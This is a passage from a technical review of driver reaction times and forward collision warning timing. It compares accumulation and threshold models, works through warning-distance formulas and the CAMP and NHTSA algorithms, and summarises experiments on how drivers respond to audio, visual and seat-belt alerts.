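Other cues can also change the total. Brake lights add to it, while a turn signal subtracts from it because it suggests that the vehicle ahead will soon be out of the way. In some of the cases in the crash data where drivers reacted latest, the vehicle ahead had signalled to leave the motorway and then stopped in its lane. Accumulation can therefore explain both the effect of expectation, which Green emphasized, and the effect of urgency, which Summala emphasized.

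The direct evidence favours accumulation over a fixed threshold, but it is limited. Of the seven publications in the review that compare the two, five favour accumulation, one finds a partial improvement and one favours the threshold. The last is about pedestrians crossing in front of a yielding vehicle, and it reused an earlier accumulation model without refitting it.

The five favourable publications are not independent. Two use the same car-following data, and the other three share an author who also co-wrote the review. Only three of the five fitted both kinds of model to the same data, and two are about steering rather than braking. In one of the braking studies, an ordinary statistical regression predicted brake timing better than an accumulation model did. Bontje and colleagues point out that nobody fitted an accumulation model to the crash recordings in the 2016 study, so those recordings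 support the idea only indirectly.

An early accumulation model reproduced drivers' braking behind a vehicle that was slowing down, but it predicted braking too early behind one that was already stopped.

### Surprise as the starting point

Looming is a good measure of danger from a vehicle straight ahead, but it is less useful for a car on a side road that fails to give way. The driver on the main road may see that car for several seconds before there is any reason to brake.

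*Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts* (Engström, Liu and colleagues, 2022) proposes measuring reaction time from the first surprising observation. The researchers work at Waymo, which develops automated vehicles. In the side-road case, the driver expects the other car to slow down, so the measurement starts when that car can no longer stop comfortably before the junction.

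Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström (2023), in *Measuring Surprise in the Wild*, describe ways to put a number on surprise. One is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the observer had given to an event:

S = −log P

With natural logarithms, an event with a 50% probability has a surprisal of 0.7, and one with a 1% probability has a surprisal of 4.6. Another measure, Bayesian surprise, is how much an observation changes the observer's beliefs. The researchers took the probabilities from a computer model trained on real traffic to predict where vehicles would go. They tested their measures on a car that suddenly cut in and on one that stopped abruptly mid-turn.

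For reaction times, Engström and colleagues used a simpler method that relies on people watching video. For a rear-end conflict, an annotator marks when the first surprising brake light or deceleration appears. Brake lights do not count if the driver could expect them, for example on the approach to a red light. The end point is when looming reaches 0.05 rad/s, by which time it should be clear that the gap is closing. The time between the two marks is the ramp-up time. In 36 rear-end crashes and near-crashes with alert drivers who were watching the road, the best-fitting line was

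reaction time = 0.63 s + 0.47 × ramp-up time

where the reaction time runs until the car responds. When the danger is obvious at once, the predicted average is 0.63 seconds. When it takes 2 seconds to become clear, the prediction is 1.57 seconds. Green's 1.25 seconds for brake lights is too long for the first case and too short for the second.

The researchers then applied this line to the same four simulator studies that the 2016 study used. In each, a vehicle overtook the driver and then braked for no apparent reason. Times are in seconds.

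| Driver's vehicle | Headway when the leader braked | Leader's deceleration | Ramp-up time | Mean reaction time | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1.3 | 0.60 g | 0.7 | 1.04 | 0.94 |
| Truck | 1.5 | 0.35 g | 2.9 | 1.82 | 2.02 |
| Car | 1.5 | 0.51 g | 2.6 | 2.18 | 1.87 |
| Car | 2.5 | 0.55 g | 3.6 | 3.16 | 2.36 |

Average reaction times for the same manoeuvre ranged from 1 to 3 seconds. The predicted times follow the right trend but are 0.8 seconds too short for the longest headway. Three of the studies had longer ramp-up times than any event used to fit the line.

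In the case of the broken-down van, the driver at first assumes that the van is moving, so the method counts reaction time from when looming reaches 0.005 rad/s. For a van 1.8 m wide and a speed of 25 m/s, that happens at 95 m. Looming reaches 0.05 rad/s at 30 m, so the ramp-up time is 2.6 seconds and the predicted reaction time is about 1.85 seconds. An attentive driver with no other clue that the van is stationary would begin to slow about 49 m away and would have to brake at 6.4 m/s² to stop in time. With a fixed reaction time of 2 seconds, counted from when the van comes into view at 200 m, the driver would start braking at 150 m.

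That calculation goes slightly beyond the range of the data, and even within that range the line predicts reaction time only roughly. The correlation between ramp-up time and reaction time was 0.55, so ramp-up time explained about 30% of the variation between events. The researchers describe the 0.05 rad/s end point as somewhat arbitrary. Their method gives annotators a rule for choosing the starting point, though the choice still involves human judgement.

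### Waiting to see what happens

Sometimes a driver has good reason to wait before reacting. When an oncoming car drifts across the centre line, it may return to its own lane, and an early swerve could put the driver in its path.

Muttart, Dinakar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts*, combined simulator data with recordings of ordinary driving. When the other vehicle crossed the line 2.5 seconds before impact, drivers braked about 1.5 seconds after the crossing, or 1.0 second before impact. With 3.5 seconds available, they braked about 2.2 seconds after the other vehicle crossed or came into view, or 1.3 seconds before impact. Both delays are roughly 60% of the time available. The researchers attribute the delay to deliberate waiting, and when the other driver steered back, later reactions were associated with successful avoidance. Slow accumulation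 of evidence would also take a roughly constant fraction of the available time, so timing alone cannot show which explanation is right.

Johnson, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Looking for an out*, tested a similar conflict in a simulator. An oncoming car steered towards the driver's lane at a steep, medium or shallow angle, with 21 or 22 drivers in each condition. Reaction times were generally about 3.5 to 4.5 seconds. Most drivers escaped the steep incursion by steering towards the opposite lane and the shallow one by steering towards the shoulder. In the medium condition, where the car headed straight for them and neither side was clearly free, most crashed. The initial time to collision was the same in all three conditions, so urgency alone can't explain the difference in outcomes.

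In *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025) built a computer model to reproduce the whole reaction, including the choice between braking and steering. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which a person acts to keep what they observe close to what they expect and prefer. The simulated driver prefers to keep its speed, stay in its lane, avoid harsh control movements and, above all, not crash.

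At each step the model estimates the other vehicle's motion from its image, but it cannot detect looming below a set level. It then predicts many possible paths for that vehicle, favouring those that obey traffic rules. If it predicts that the current plan will probably end badly, surprise builds up, and when the total reaches a boundary the model searches for a new plan. In one simulation, both cars were travelling at 15 m/s with a headway of 1.5 seconds when the leader braked hard. The reaction time was 1.4 seconds, made up of 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, another 0.6 to accumulate enough surprise and 0.2 for the simulated driver's foot movement.

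The researchers adjusted the model by hand to match published results on rear-end conflicts and the data from Johnson's simulator. The adjusted model reproduced the longer reaction times at longer headways, the harder braking in more urgent situations and the high crash rate in the medium incursion. They then tested it, without further adjustment, on a Canadian simulator study in which a car turned right into the driver's lane without giving way. The model's median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of those of the human drivers, and the model and the human drivers both crashed often in the same version of the scenario.

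The model reproduced the timing of people's steering less well. In the shallow incursion, it typically steered at least half a second too late. Its reaction times also varied less than those of real drivers, as expected when every simulated driver has the same settings.

With accumulation removed, the model reacted much faster than people and avoided every crash in the version of the Canadian scenario where many people had crashed. Without the limit on detecting looming, it braked too early at long headways. This is good evidence that the model needs both parts to behave like a person, though another model might produce the same behaviour differently. Waymo (2026) now uses the model, under the name Reference Driver, to assess how well its vehicles avoid collisions.

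### The case for a fixed figure

A fixed reaction time is much easier to build into a product and to test. With a fixed time, an assumed deceleration and the speeds of the two vehicles, a tester can calculate when a warning is due and check on a track whether it came. To check a rule that depended on surprise, the tester and the manufacturer would first have to agree on what the driver expected. Looming is easier to calculate than surprise, and some warning algorithms use inverse time-to-collision.

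A warning tone also removes part of the original objection, because it starts at a definite moment. It is most useful to a driver who is looking elsewhere, and Markkula and colleagues accept that a reaction time makes more sense for drivers who look back late than for those who watch the danger develop. But they add that in two simulator studies drivers' reactions to a warning still depended on urgency. They suggest that, until there is more evidence, cautious estimates of a warning's benefit should assume that it only brings the driver's eyes back to the road.

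A designer can also use a fixed reaction time as an allowance without assuming that it describes how people react. The fitted line gives average reaction times of 0.63 to about 1.7 seconds over the range of ramp-up times in the 36 real events. A two-second allowance covers all of these averages, but the margin is smallest when danger develops slowly, which is also when drivers' reaction times vary most.

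The same figure is harder to defend as a model of what a human driver would have done. Bontje and colleagues cite a test of a simulated driver intended as a standard for automated vehicles. The simulated driver had a fixed reaction time and began braking later than human drivers had in real near-misses.

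## Turning a reaction time into a warning distance

A collision warning system keeps recalculating the smallest gap at which an alert would still leave the driver room to brake, and it sounds the alert when the real gap shrinks to that size. Sensors measure the car's own speed, the gap and how fast the gap is closing. The designer has to assume how long the driver takes to react, how hard the driver then brakes, how much delay the electronics and brakes add, and how much space should remain after braking.

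The warning distance R is the gap closed during the delay and during braking, plus the margin. The example in this section assumes a car travelling at v = 25 m/s (90 km/h) and a driver who reacts in t = 2 s and brakes at a = 5 m/s². It sets the margin to zero and ignores the system delay, which would add to t.

### Stopped, slower and braking vehicles

If the vehicle ahead has stopped, the warning distance is simply the stopping distance:

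R = v·t + v²/(2a)

Dividing by v gives the TTC at the moment of the warning, t + v/(2a).

| Reaction time | Distance while reacting | Warning distance | TTC at the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s | 37.5 m | 100 m | 4.0 s |
| 2.0 s | 50 m | 112.5 m | 4.5 s |
| 2.5 s | 62.5 m | 125 m | 5.0 s |

If the vehicle ahead is moving at a steady lower speed, the driver only has to slow down to that speed. The closing speed Δv replaces v:

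R = Δv·t + Δv²/(2a)

A driver going 25 m/s behind a car going 15 m/s closes on it at 10 m/s. The gap shrinks by 20 m while the driver reacts and by another 10 m while the driver brakes. The warning distance is therefore only 30 m, which corresponds to a time to collision (TTC) of 3 seconds.

A braking vehicle is harder to deal with, because the gap closes faster and faster while the driver reacts. Suppose the leader is travelling at v_L when it begins to brake at a_L. If it comes to rest before the follower does, its own stopping distance adds to the room available:

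R = v·t + v²/(2a) − v_L²/(2a_L)

When both cars start at 25 m/s and brake at 5 m/s², their braking distances cancel and the warning distance R is 50 m, a headway of 2 seconds. If the leader instead brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in 39 m and R rises to 73 m.

A leader that brakes gently may still be moving when the follower has slowed to the same speed. The gap is smallest at that moment, so the formula has to stop there:

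R = Δv·t + ½·a_L·t² + (Δv + a_L·t)²/(2(a − a_L))

With the leader braking at 3 m/s², the gap shrinks by 6 m during the reaction time and by another 9 m before the speeds match, so R is 15 m. The stopping-distance formula would give only 8 m, and the cars would collide while both were still moving. Smith and Zhang (2004) credit Burgett and colleagues with showing in 1998 why an algorithm must tell these cases apart. Their review, *SAfety VEhicles using adaptive Interface Technology (Task 9)*, was written at the car-parts company Delphi for a US government project.

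### Reaction time or braking rate?

The assumed braking rate affects the warning distance at least as much as the assumed reaction time. For the stopped car, with a 2-second reaction time:

| Assumed braking (m/s²) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning distance (m) | 154 | 128 | 112.5 | 102 | 89 |

At 25 m/s, a driver who brakes at 4 m/s² instead of 5 m/s² needs about 16 m more to stop, roughly the distance added by reacting 0.6 seconds later. Overestimating the braking rate causes a larger error in the warning distance than underestimating it by the same amount. If the assumed rate is 5 m/s², a driver who brakes at 3 m/s² needs 42 m more than predicted, while one who brakes at 7 m/s² needs 18 m less.

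With these assumptions, a driver travelling below 20 m/s (72 km/h) covers more ground reacting than braking, so a 10% error in the reaction time matters more than a 10% error in the braking rate. Above that speed, the reverse is generally true.

Designers have disagreed much more about braking than about reaction time. The table applies three published algorithms to the stopped car. The first two come from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, and the third from a research programme described below.

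| Algorithm | Reaction time | Assumed braking | Warning distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA, 1998 | 1.5 s | 0.75 g | 82 m |
| NHTSA, 2002 | 1.5 s | 0.55 g | 97 m |
| CAMP, 2003 | 1.18 s | 0.37 g | 121 m |

The NHTSA distances include a 2 m margin, and the CAMP distance includes 0.2 seconds for the brakes. The algorithm with the shortest reaction time gives the earliest warning because its designers expected the gentlest braking. Its warning distance is almost the same as the 120 m given by a 2-second reaction time, 0.3 seconds for the brakes and braking at 5 m/s². The reaction time in a warning algorithm is therefore a poor guide to how cautious the algorithm is.

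Smith and Zhang describe a comparison by Lee, McGehee and colleagues in which warnings timed for braking at 0.4 g reduced collisions by 81%, and later warnings timed for 0.75 g reduced them by 50%. Collision energy fell by similar amounts, 91% and 88%, because the later warning made most of the crashes it did not prevent far less severe.

### Measuring when drivers brake at the last second

Ford and General Motors formed the Crash Avoidance Metrics Partnership (CAMP) to introduce crash-avoidance technology sooner. CAMP worked with NHTSA on the timing of warnings, and its researchers wanted to know when drivers feel they must brake hard.

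The researchers could not safely ask people to brake at the last moment behind a real car, so they built a target that a driver could hit, a moulded copy of the back of a car mounted on a light trailer. Another car towed the trailer on a beam about 12 m long that collapsed on impact. The target could survive a collision at a closing speed of 16 km/h. A test driver with a second brake pedal sat beside each participant.

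NHTSA's *Development and Validation of Functional Definitions and Evaluation Procedures For Collision Warning/Avoidance* (1999) describes the first study, in which 108 drivers approached the target at 30 to 60 mph (48 to 97 km/h) while the target stood still or braked at up to 0.39 g. The car gave no warnings. The experimenters told the drivers to brake at the last possible moment, using normal pressure in some trials and braking hard in others.

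Kiefer, Cassar and colleagues (2003), in *Forward Collision Warning Requirements Project Final Report*, tested 72 more drivers at another track and added a target moving at a steady lower speed. The two studies together gave 3,536 braking trials for modelling. The participants were ordinary drivers new to the task, but they knew they were about to brake, so these trials show how late people are willing to brake, not how quickly they react.

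For each trial, the researchers calculated the required deceleration, which is the constant braking rate that would just avoid the collision from the moment braking began. It varied little with the driver's age or sex but greatly with the situation. When drivers had to brake or steer as late as they could, the average ranged from 0.07 g to 0.50 g across situations. Kiefer and colleagues concluded that assuming any single rate, such as 0.3 g, would make warnings seem too early in some situations and too late in others.

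The trials also suggested a warning threshold at the 95th percentile of required deceleration for normal braking. In nearly every situation, this was close to the median for hard braking. Almost all drivers who mean to brake normally have already begun by that point, so a warning timed for it should rarely bother them. Most drivers can also brake harder than the threshold requires. In the 1999 study, when the target braked hardest, about 85% of drivers achieved an average of at least 0.36 g from 30 mph and 0.46 g from 60 mph.

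### The two CAMP models

The required-deceleration model predicts the median for hard braking from the situation. With decelerations as positive numbers and the closing speed in m/s, the 2003 version is

a/g = 0.164 + 0.668·(a_L/g) + 0.0082·Δv − 0.078 (the last term only if the leader is moving)

For a driver approaching the stopped car at 25 m/s, this gives 0.37 g, or 3.6 m/s², so braking should begin 86 m away. For the car moving at 15 m/s, it gives 0.17 g, and braking should begin at 30 m. Under the simple rule with 5 m/s², the driver would not brake until the gap to this car was 10 m, which is enough to avoid a collision but later than most people would choose.

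The second term increases the follower's assumed braking rate as the leader brakes harder, which delays the warning compared with a fixed rate. Smith and Zhang find this counterintuitive. They suggest that drivers in the trials braked late behind a hard-braking target because people are poor at seeing deceleration, and that a model fitted to those drivers reproduces this weakness. The objection is serious because a warning is most useful where drivers judge badly. The model does at least describe what drivers regard as reasonable. When CAMP tested warnings with the model's timing, drivers who were expecting to brake rated them "just right" on average.

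The model also needs an accurate value for the leader's deceleration, which is difficult to measure from the car behind. While looking for an alternative, Kiefer and colleagues noticed that if the driver does nothing and the leader is stopped or moving at a constant speed, the required deceleration grows at a fractional rate of 1/TTC. At a TTC of 4 seconds, for example, it is growing at 25% per second. Drivers can also sense 1/TTC from looming.

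They used it to estimate the probability p that a situation is one in which drivers brake hard and not normally:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

For a stopped vehicle, with speeds in m/s,

x = −9.073 + 24.225·(Δv/R) + 0.1195·v

where R is the gap when braking begins. The researchers found that p = 0.75 worked well as the point at which the driver should start braking. Solving for inverse TTC gives the threshold

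Δv/R = 0.42 − 0.0049·v

*Developing an inverse time-to-collision crash alert timing approach* (Kiefer, Leblanc and Flannagan, 2005) describes an inverse-TTC threshold that falls linearly as speed rises. Braking should start at a TTC of 2.9 seconds at 15 m/s and 3.4 seconds at 25 m/s. At 25 m/s, that is a distance of 84 m, compared with 86 m from the required-deceleration model.

Two similar equations cover a leader moving at a steady speed and a leader that is braking. The sensors only have to identify which of the three cases applies; they don't have to measure how hard the leader is braking.

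Kiefer and colleagues scored both models on the same trials they had used to fit them, so new drivers would be a harder test. They called a prediction early if the driver had braked normally from a smaller gap, and late if it would have required harder braking than about 85% of drivers had managed in the first study. The inverse-TTC model was early in 4.4% of cases and late in 4.6%, compared with 6.9% and 9.0% for the required-deceleration model.

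### The reaction time CAMP assumed

Both models give only the point where braking should begin. To find out how much earlier to sound the alert, CAMP surprised drivers who did not know that the car had a warning system. An experimenter asked the driver to look for a nonexistent indicator light on the instrument panel. The target, travelling ahead at about 30 mph, then braked at about 0.37 g without brake lights, and the alert sounded.

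Smith and Zhang report a median time from alert to brake of 0.92 seconds. The 85th percentile was 1.18 seconds and the 95th was 1.52. These times are under two seconds even though the drivers were looking away from the road. In CAMP's three surprise studies, 104 of 108 drivers avoided the target.

The 1999 report recommends a reaction time of 1.18 seconds for timing the alert, and it limits how early or late the warning can come. The earliest acceptable warning allows for a reaction of 1.52 seconds and the gentle braking of the required-deceleration model. The latest allows for 1.18 seconds and the harder braking that 85% of drivers achieved. For the stopped car in the example, with 0.2 seconds for the brakes, those limits are about 126 m and 107 m, less than 0.8 seconds of driving apart. The 112.5 m from the simple rule falls between them.

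The later limit combines the 85th-percentile reaction time with a braking level that 85% of drivers could reach. More than 85% of drivers should be able to stop in time if warned at that limit, unless the drivers who react slowly also brake weakly.

Kiefer, Cassar and colleagues (2005), in *Forward Collision Warning Requirements Project Tasks 2 and 3a Final Report*, tested the warning timing on 260 more drivers, this time assuming a reaction time of 1.52 seconds. Each driver was busy with a task, such as dialling a long number or solving a spoken logic puzzle, when the surprise came. The test driver had to step in for 6.8% of drivers who had a warning and 13.2% of those who did not. Only 38 drivers had no warning, so the 13.2% represents about five people and the size of the benefit is uncertain. The warning helped drivers whose task made them look down, but the researchers found no benefit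 for those whose eyes were on the road.

In another experiment, the researchers blocked the driver's view of the road during the approach and restored it at about the moment a warned driver would look up. Drivers then braked successfully without help in more than 85% of trials. This experiment tested the timing in a wider range of situations than the surprise trials, where both cars were nearly always travelling at 30 mph before the target braked.

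### Fixed time-to-collision and headway rules

A designer can avoid most of this calculation by choosing a single TTC or headway. Graham and Hirst found that drivers tend to start braking about 4 seconds before a collision, and recommended warning them at about 5 seconds. Engineers at Motorola investigated a headway rule. Such a rule would be easy to explain because most US driving authorities already advise drivers to keep a headway of at least two seconds.

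The table compares the warning distances given by the full calculation (2-second reaction, braking at 5 m/s²), a fixed TTC of 4.5 seconds and a fixed headway of 2 seconds.

| Situation | Full calculation | TTC 4.5 s | Headway 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s towards a stopped car | 30 m | 45 m | 20 m |
| 25 m/s towards a stopped car | 112.5 m | 112.5 m | 50 m |
| 35 m/s towards a stopped car | 192.5 m | 157.5 m | 70 m |
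| 25 m/s behind a car at a steady 15 m/s | 30 m | 45 m | 50 m |
| Both at 25 m/s, leader starts braking at 5 m/s² | 50 m | no warning yet | 50 m |
| Both at a steady 25 m/s | no warning | no warning | 50 m |

To stop behind a stationary car, a driver needs a TTC of t + v/(2a), which rises with speed, so the fixed TTC is right at only one speed. If drivers brake at 5 m/s², the warning comes 1.5 seconds too early at 10 m/s and 1 second too late at 35 m/s. Hirst and Graham later proposed a threshold that increases with speed. By the formula, the threshold should increase by 0.1 seconds for every extra 1 m/s of closing speed at that braking rate.

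The fixed rule fails more dangerously when the leader brakes. Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 m/s, 60 m apart, and the leader starts to brake at 5 m/s². The full calculation gives a warning 0.4 seconds later, when the TTC is still about 30 seconds. The fixed rule gives no warning until 2.2 seconds after the leader began to brake. A driver who then takes 2 seconds to react and brakes at 5 m/s² hits the leader at about 75 km/h.

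The headway rule works well when both cars are travelling at the same speed, because the headway the follower needs then equals the reaction time. It fails when the speeds differ. A driver travelling at 25 m/s who gets a warning 50 m from a stopped car and takes 2 seconds to react will hit the car before braking. Smith and Zhang cite an estimate that in 75% of rear-end crashes the two cars had not been in steady following beforehand, so this weakness affects most of the crashes that a warning should prevent.

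The full calculation has its own blind spot, because it triggers no warning when two cars travel at the same steady speed, even if they are almost touching. Designers can cover this case with a minimum gap (the 2 m margin in the NHTSA algorithms) or with a milder, earlier alert based on headway. General Motors combined headway and TTC for such an alert in a field trial. CAMP preferred a single alert, to limit nuisance alerts, which are those the driver considers unnecessary.

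### What SAE J2400 asks for

SAE's *Human Factors in Forward Collision Warning Systems* (J2400, 2003) covers warning systems in cars, vans and light trucks, including systems that owners add later. It is an information report that contains requirements for how the system operates and presents alerts, and methods for testing whether it can warn of rear-end collisions. It does not cover heavy trucks or how a warning should work with adaptive cruise control.

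J2400 also recommends keeping the visual alert out of the usual dashboard position. According to *Evaluation of Forward Collision Warning System Visual Alert Candidates and SAE J2400*, this is because a light there may draw the driver's eyes away from the vehicle ahead. A driver who looks at the dashboard first will probably take longer to reach the brake than the calculation allows.

### Where the calculation breaks down

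CAMP ran its trials on straight, level, dry roads, nearly all of them in daylight. In the 1999 study, instruments on the lead car also sent its deceleration to the warning system. A system in traffic cannot count on these conditions or on receiving that measurement.

**Unknown lead braking.** A radar measures the gap and the closing speed, so the system has to estimate the lead car's deceleration from changes in speed, and that estimate can be late or wrong. Even a correct estimate can become outdated if the lead car starts braking harder. In some of the 2005 trials, the target braked at 0.15 g for about 1.2 seconds and then at 0.39 g. If both cars in the worked example start at 25 m/s, the warning distance is 4 m for the gentler braking and 31 m for the harder. A system that assumes the gentler braking would therefore not warn a driver following at 25 m, who is already within the warning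 distance for the harder braking.

The inverse-TTC model only partly avoids this problem. It can calculate where braking should begin without the leader's exact deceleration, but the system still needs that value to predict how much the gap will shrink while the driver reacts.

**Wet and icy roads.** Tyre grip limits how hard a driver can brake. Smith and Zhang give coefficients of friction from 0.8 on a bare, dry road to 0.1 on wet ice, which correspond to maximum decelerations of about 7.8 and 1 m/s². If a wet road limits the driver in the example to 4 m/s², the warning distance for a stopped car rises from 112.5 to 128 m. On wet ice it would be about 370 m. The 1999 requirements specified a detection range of only 100 m, which at 25 m/s is too short even for the latest acceptable warning on a dry road.

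A car can try to estimate the grip, but a wrong estimate can lead to nuisance alerts. In pilot tests for one field trial, a system adjusted its alert timing using unreliable clues such as air temperature and wiper use, which contributed to an almost threefold increase in these alerts.

**Drivers who are already braking.** The calculation allows time for the driver to react, but the driver may already have done so. A driver who is 100 m from the stopped car and braking steadily at 3.5 m/s² will stop in 89 m, but a rule based only on speed and distance would still sound the alert. Kiefer and colleagues therefore suggest suppressing the warning when the driver is braking. However, a driver who brakes at only 2 m/s² needs 156 m to stop and would then get no warning.

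Drivers who intend to change lanes cause a similar difficulty. Moving one lane sideways takes about the same time at any speed, but stopping takes longer at higher speeds. In the CAMP trials at 60 mph, drivers generally began last-second steering later than last-second braking. In a preliminary model, hard steering starts at a TTC of 2.7 seconds at any speed. For the stopped car that is 67 m away, much closer than the 84 m at which braking should begin. About 16% of the drivers' normal last-second lane changes started closer to the target than the braking point in the inverse-TTC model, and the alert would sound even before that point. NHTSA noted the concern about basing a warning on braking data alone.

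**Curves.** The formulas apply only when the object ahead is in the driver's path. On a bend, a guardrail or parked car may be straight ahead of the sensor but outside the lane, while a stopped car in the lane may be off to one side. The CAMP requirements define a warning zone that follows the lane, so the system has to determine where the road goes. The international standard for these systems (ISO, 2013) treats performance on curves separately.

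**Cut-ins.** A car that changes lanes can appear at a distance that is already too short. Suppose a car doing 15 m/s moves in 20 m ahead of the driver in the example. The warning distance is 30 m, so the alert sounds at once, but a driver who takes 2 seconds to react uses up the whole gap before braking. One who reacts in 1 second can just avoid the collision. Changing the reaction time assumed in the algorithm can't make the alert sound any earlier, although a system that predicts the lane change could gain some time. The crash analysis behind the CAMP work attributed 1% of all crashes to cut-ins, compared with 12% to inattentive drivers running into the vehicle ahead.

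NHTSA ran several warning algorithms on recordings of ordinary traffic from a study of 100 instrumented cars, and found that they would probably have produced more alerts than drivers would accept. With the algorithm that produced the fewest alerts, about 20 to 25% of drivers would have avoided crashes like those in the test by braking at 0.5 g in response.

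## What a warning does to the driver, and what an early one costs

In most experiments, warned drivers brake on average 1.1 to 1.6 seconds after the alert. The alert saves time by making a distracted driver look up sooner. Once the driver is watching the road, the rest of the reaction takes about as long as it would without one.

### Which part of the reaction gets shorter

Lee, McGehee and colleagues (2002), in *Driver distraction, warning algorithm parameters, and driver response to imminent rear-end collisions*, put 120 drivers in a simulator and told them they were there to judge its realism. Occasionally a voice asked the driver to press a button near the mirror and count how often the digit four appeared on a rapidly changing display. Twice in the session, pressing the button also made the car ahead brake at 0.40 or 0.55 g.

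A third of the drivers had no warning. The others heard a tone and saw an icon, timed by a NHTSA formula that allows the driver 1.5 seconds to react. The early warning was calculated for a driver who brakes at 0.40 g, and it sounded on average 0.15 seconds after the car ahead began to brake. The late warning was calculated for braking at 0.75 g and sounded after 1.34 seconds.

| | Early warning | Late warning | No warning |
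|---|---|---|---|
| Situations that ended in a collision | 8.8% | 22.5% | 45.5% |
| Lead car braking to accelerator release | 1.35 s | 2.10 s | 2.21 s |
| Warning to accelerator release | 1.14 s | 0.76 s | – |
| First braking to hardest braking | 1.91 s | 1.74 s | 1.42 s |

The warning did not reliably change how long drivers took to move their foot from the accelerator to the brake. Drivers with the early warning began braking sooner only because they had released the accelerator sooner, and they then pressed the brake more gradually.

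The late warning halved the number of collisions even though it barely changed the average time drivers took to release the accelerator. It seems to have helped mainly the slowest drivers. In 34 events, drivers took about 3 seconds to release the accelerator, and 85% of those events ended in a collision. Drivers had no warning in 24 of the 34 events, a late warning in seven and an early warning in three.

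Lee and colleagues also estimate that the early warning cut collision severity by 96.5% and the late one by 87.5%. These figures are too high, because they come from squaring an average collision speed that counts every avoided crash as zero. Among the drivers who did crash, the average impact speed was about 10 m/s with the early warning or no warning, and 7.5 m/s with the late one. If every crash in each group had happened at that group's average speed, total collision energy would have fallen by about 82% with the early warning and 75% with the late one. The similar figures from Smith and Zhang in the previous section may have the same flaw.

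Truck drivers show the same pattern. *Evaluation of Heavy-Vehicle Collision Warning Interfaces* (Tidwell, Soccolich and Hanowski, 2026) analysed 59 of them driving at 72 km/h on a closed road. The car ahead braked at 0.6 g while each driver was reaching behind the seat for a red pen that did not exist. At a TTC of 3 seconds, 39 of the drivers got a warning tone and icon, and the other 20 got no warning.

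The alerted drivers released the accelerator after 0.54 seconds and braked after 1.13 seconds. The others took 0.87 and 1.47 seconds, measured from the same TTC. Both groups took about 0.6 seconds to move from the accelerator to the brake, so the alerted drivers braked about a third of a second sooner because they released the accelerator sooner.

Alerted drivers were faster by day and by night, but the evidence for each comparison is weak. At night they averaged 0.78 seconds to the brake, or 1.05 seconds when the icon appeared a second after the tone, compared with 1.22 seconds without an alert. By day they averaged 1.41 seconds, or 1.22 seconds with the delayed icon, compared with 1.72 seconds without an alert. Each group had only nine or ten drivers, and the only significant difference was between alerted drivers at night and unalerted drivers by day, which mixes the effect of the alert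 with that of the time of day. Tidwell and colleagues also excluded drivers who noticed the braking car before the alert, so the reduction in reaction time applies only to drivers who had not yet noticed it.

### Sound, light or a tug on the seat belt

Forkenbrock, Snyder and colleagues (2011), in *A Test Track Protocol for Assessing Forward Collision Warning Driver-Vehicle Interface Effectiveness*, compared kinds of alert with drivers who had much less time to react. The 64 drivers followed a car round a test track and, when told to, turned towards the front passenger's headrest to read three numbers from a small screen. As they read, the car ahead swerved away and revealed a stationary balloon car. The alert came at a TTC of 2.1 seconds.

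One of the eight groups of drivers had no alert. The other seven had a light projected on the windscreen, a repeated beep, a motor that tightened the seat belt (a pretensioner), or some combination of these. The light made no significant difference to reaction times because drivers who had turned away could not see it. The table therefore combines groups that differed only in whether they had the light.

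| Alert | Avoided the balloon car | TTC on looking up | Looking up to braking | Alert to braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or light only | 0 of 16 | 0.69 s | 0.48 s | 1.89 s |
| Beep | 2 of 16 | 0.93 s | 0.42 s | 1.52 s |
| Belt | 8 of 16 | 1.18 s | 0.48 s | 1.30 s |
| Beep and belt | 7 of 16 | 1.34 s | 0.48 s | 1.18 s |

Drivers warned by the belt looked up soonest. After looking up, all the groups took just under half a second to brake, and the small differences between groups were not significant.

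Even so, 17 of the 32 drivers with a belt alert (53.1%) hit the balloon car, probably in large part because the alert came late. A driver who brakes 1.18 seconds after the alert is by then 0.92 seconds from the car and, decelerating at 8 m/s², can stop in time only from below about 53 km/h. Of the 17 drivers in the whole experiment who avoided the car, 16 steered and one braked without steering.

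An earlier trial in the same project shows how much faster people respond when they expect an alert. Eight people sat in a parked car and braked whenever they noticed an alert, 92 times each. They took 0.53 seconds on average to respond to the belt and 0.75 seconds to the beep. On the track, where the alert was a surprise, the averages were 1.44 and 1.60 seconds. Laboratory response times are therefore a poor guide to how much time a designer should allow for a driver to respond to a warning.

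Making an alert more insistent seems to do little once the driver has noticed it. Lee and colleagues tested another 40 drivers with their tone at volumes from 65 to 85 decibels and found no consistent effect. *A Comparison of Different Informative Vibrotactile Forward Collision Warnings* (Gray, Ho and Spence, 2014) describes a simulator experiment with vibrations at the waist. Drivers braked sooner with a vibration that built up according to the closing speed than with no warning, but not significantly sooner than with a constant vibration.

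Where drivers look first after an alert could also matter. About a fifth of the truck drivers looked first at the icon on the instrument panel when it appeared with the tone. When the icon appeared a second later, all of them looked first at the road, but they braked no sooner. Three quarters of the alerted drivers thought the icon was necessary, because it showed them what the tone meant.

### Does a warned driver still need two seconds?

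Most warned drivers need less time than that. In the CAMP experiments described in the previous section, 95% of surprised drivers braked within 1.52 seconds of the alert. In the balloon-car experiment, the slowest driver given both the beep and the belt warning took 1.83 seconds, and the slowest given only the beep took 2.14 seconds. That experiment could not have measured much longer times, because a driver who did nothing reached the balloon car within 2.1 seconds.

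The ten truck drivers who got the tone and icon together by day had a median of 1.02 seconds, a mean of 1.41 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so at least one of them must have taken more than two seconds. A two-second allowance is therefore reasonable as an upper percentile for warned drivers, but it does not cover everyone.

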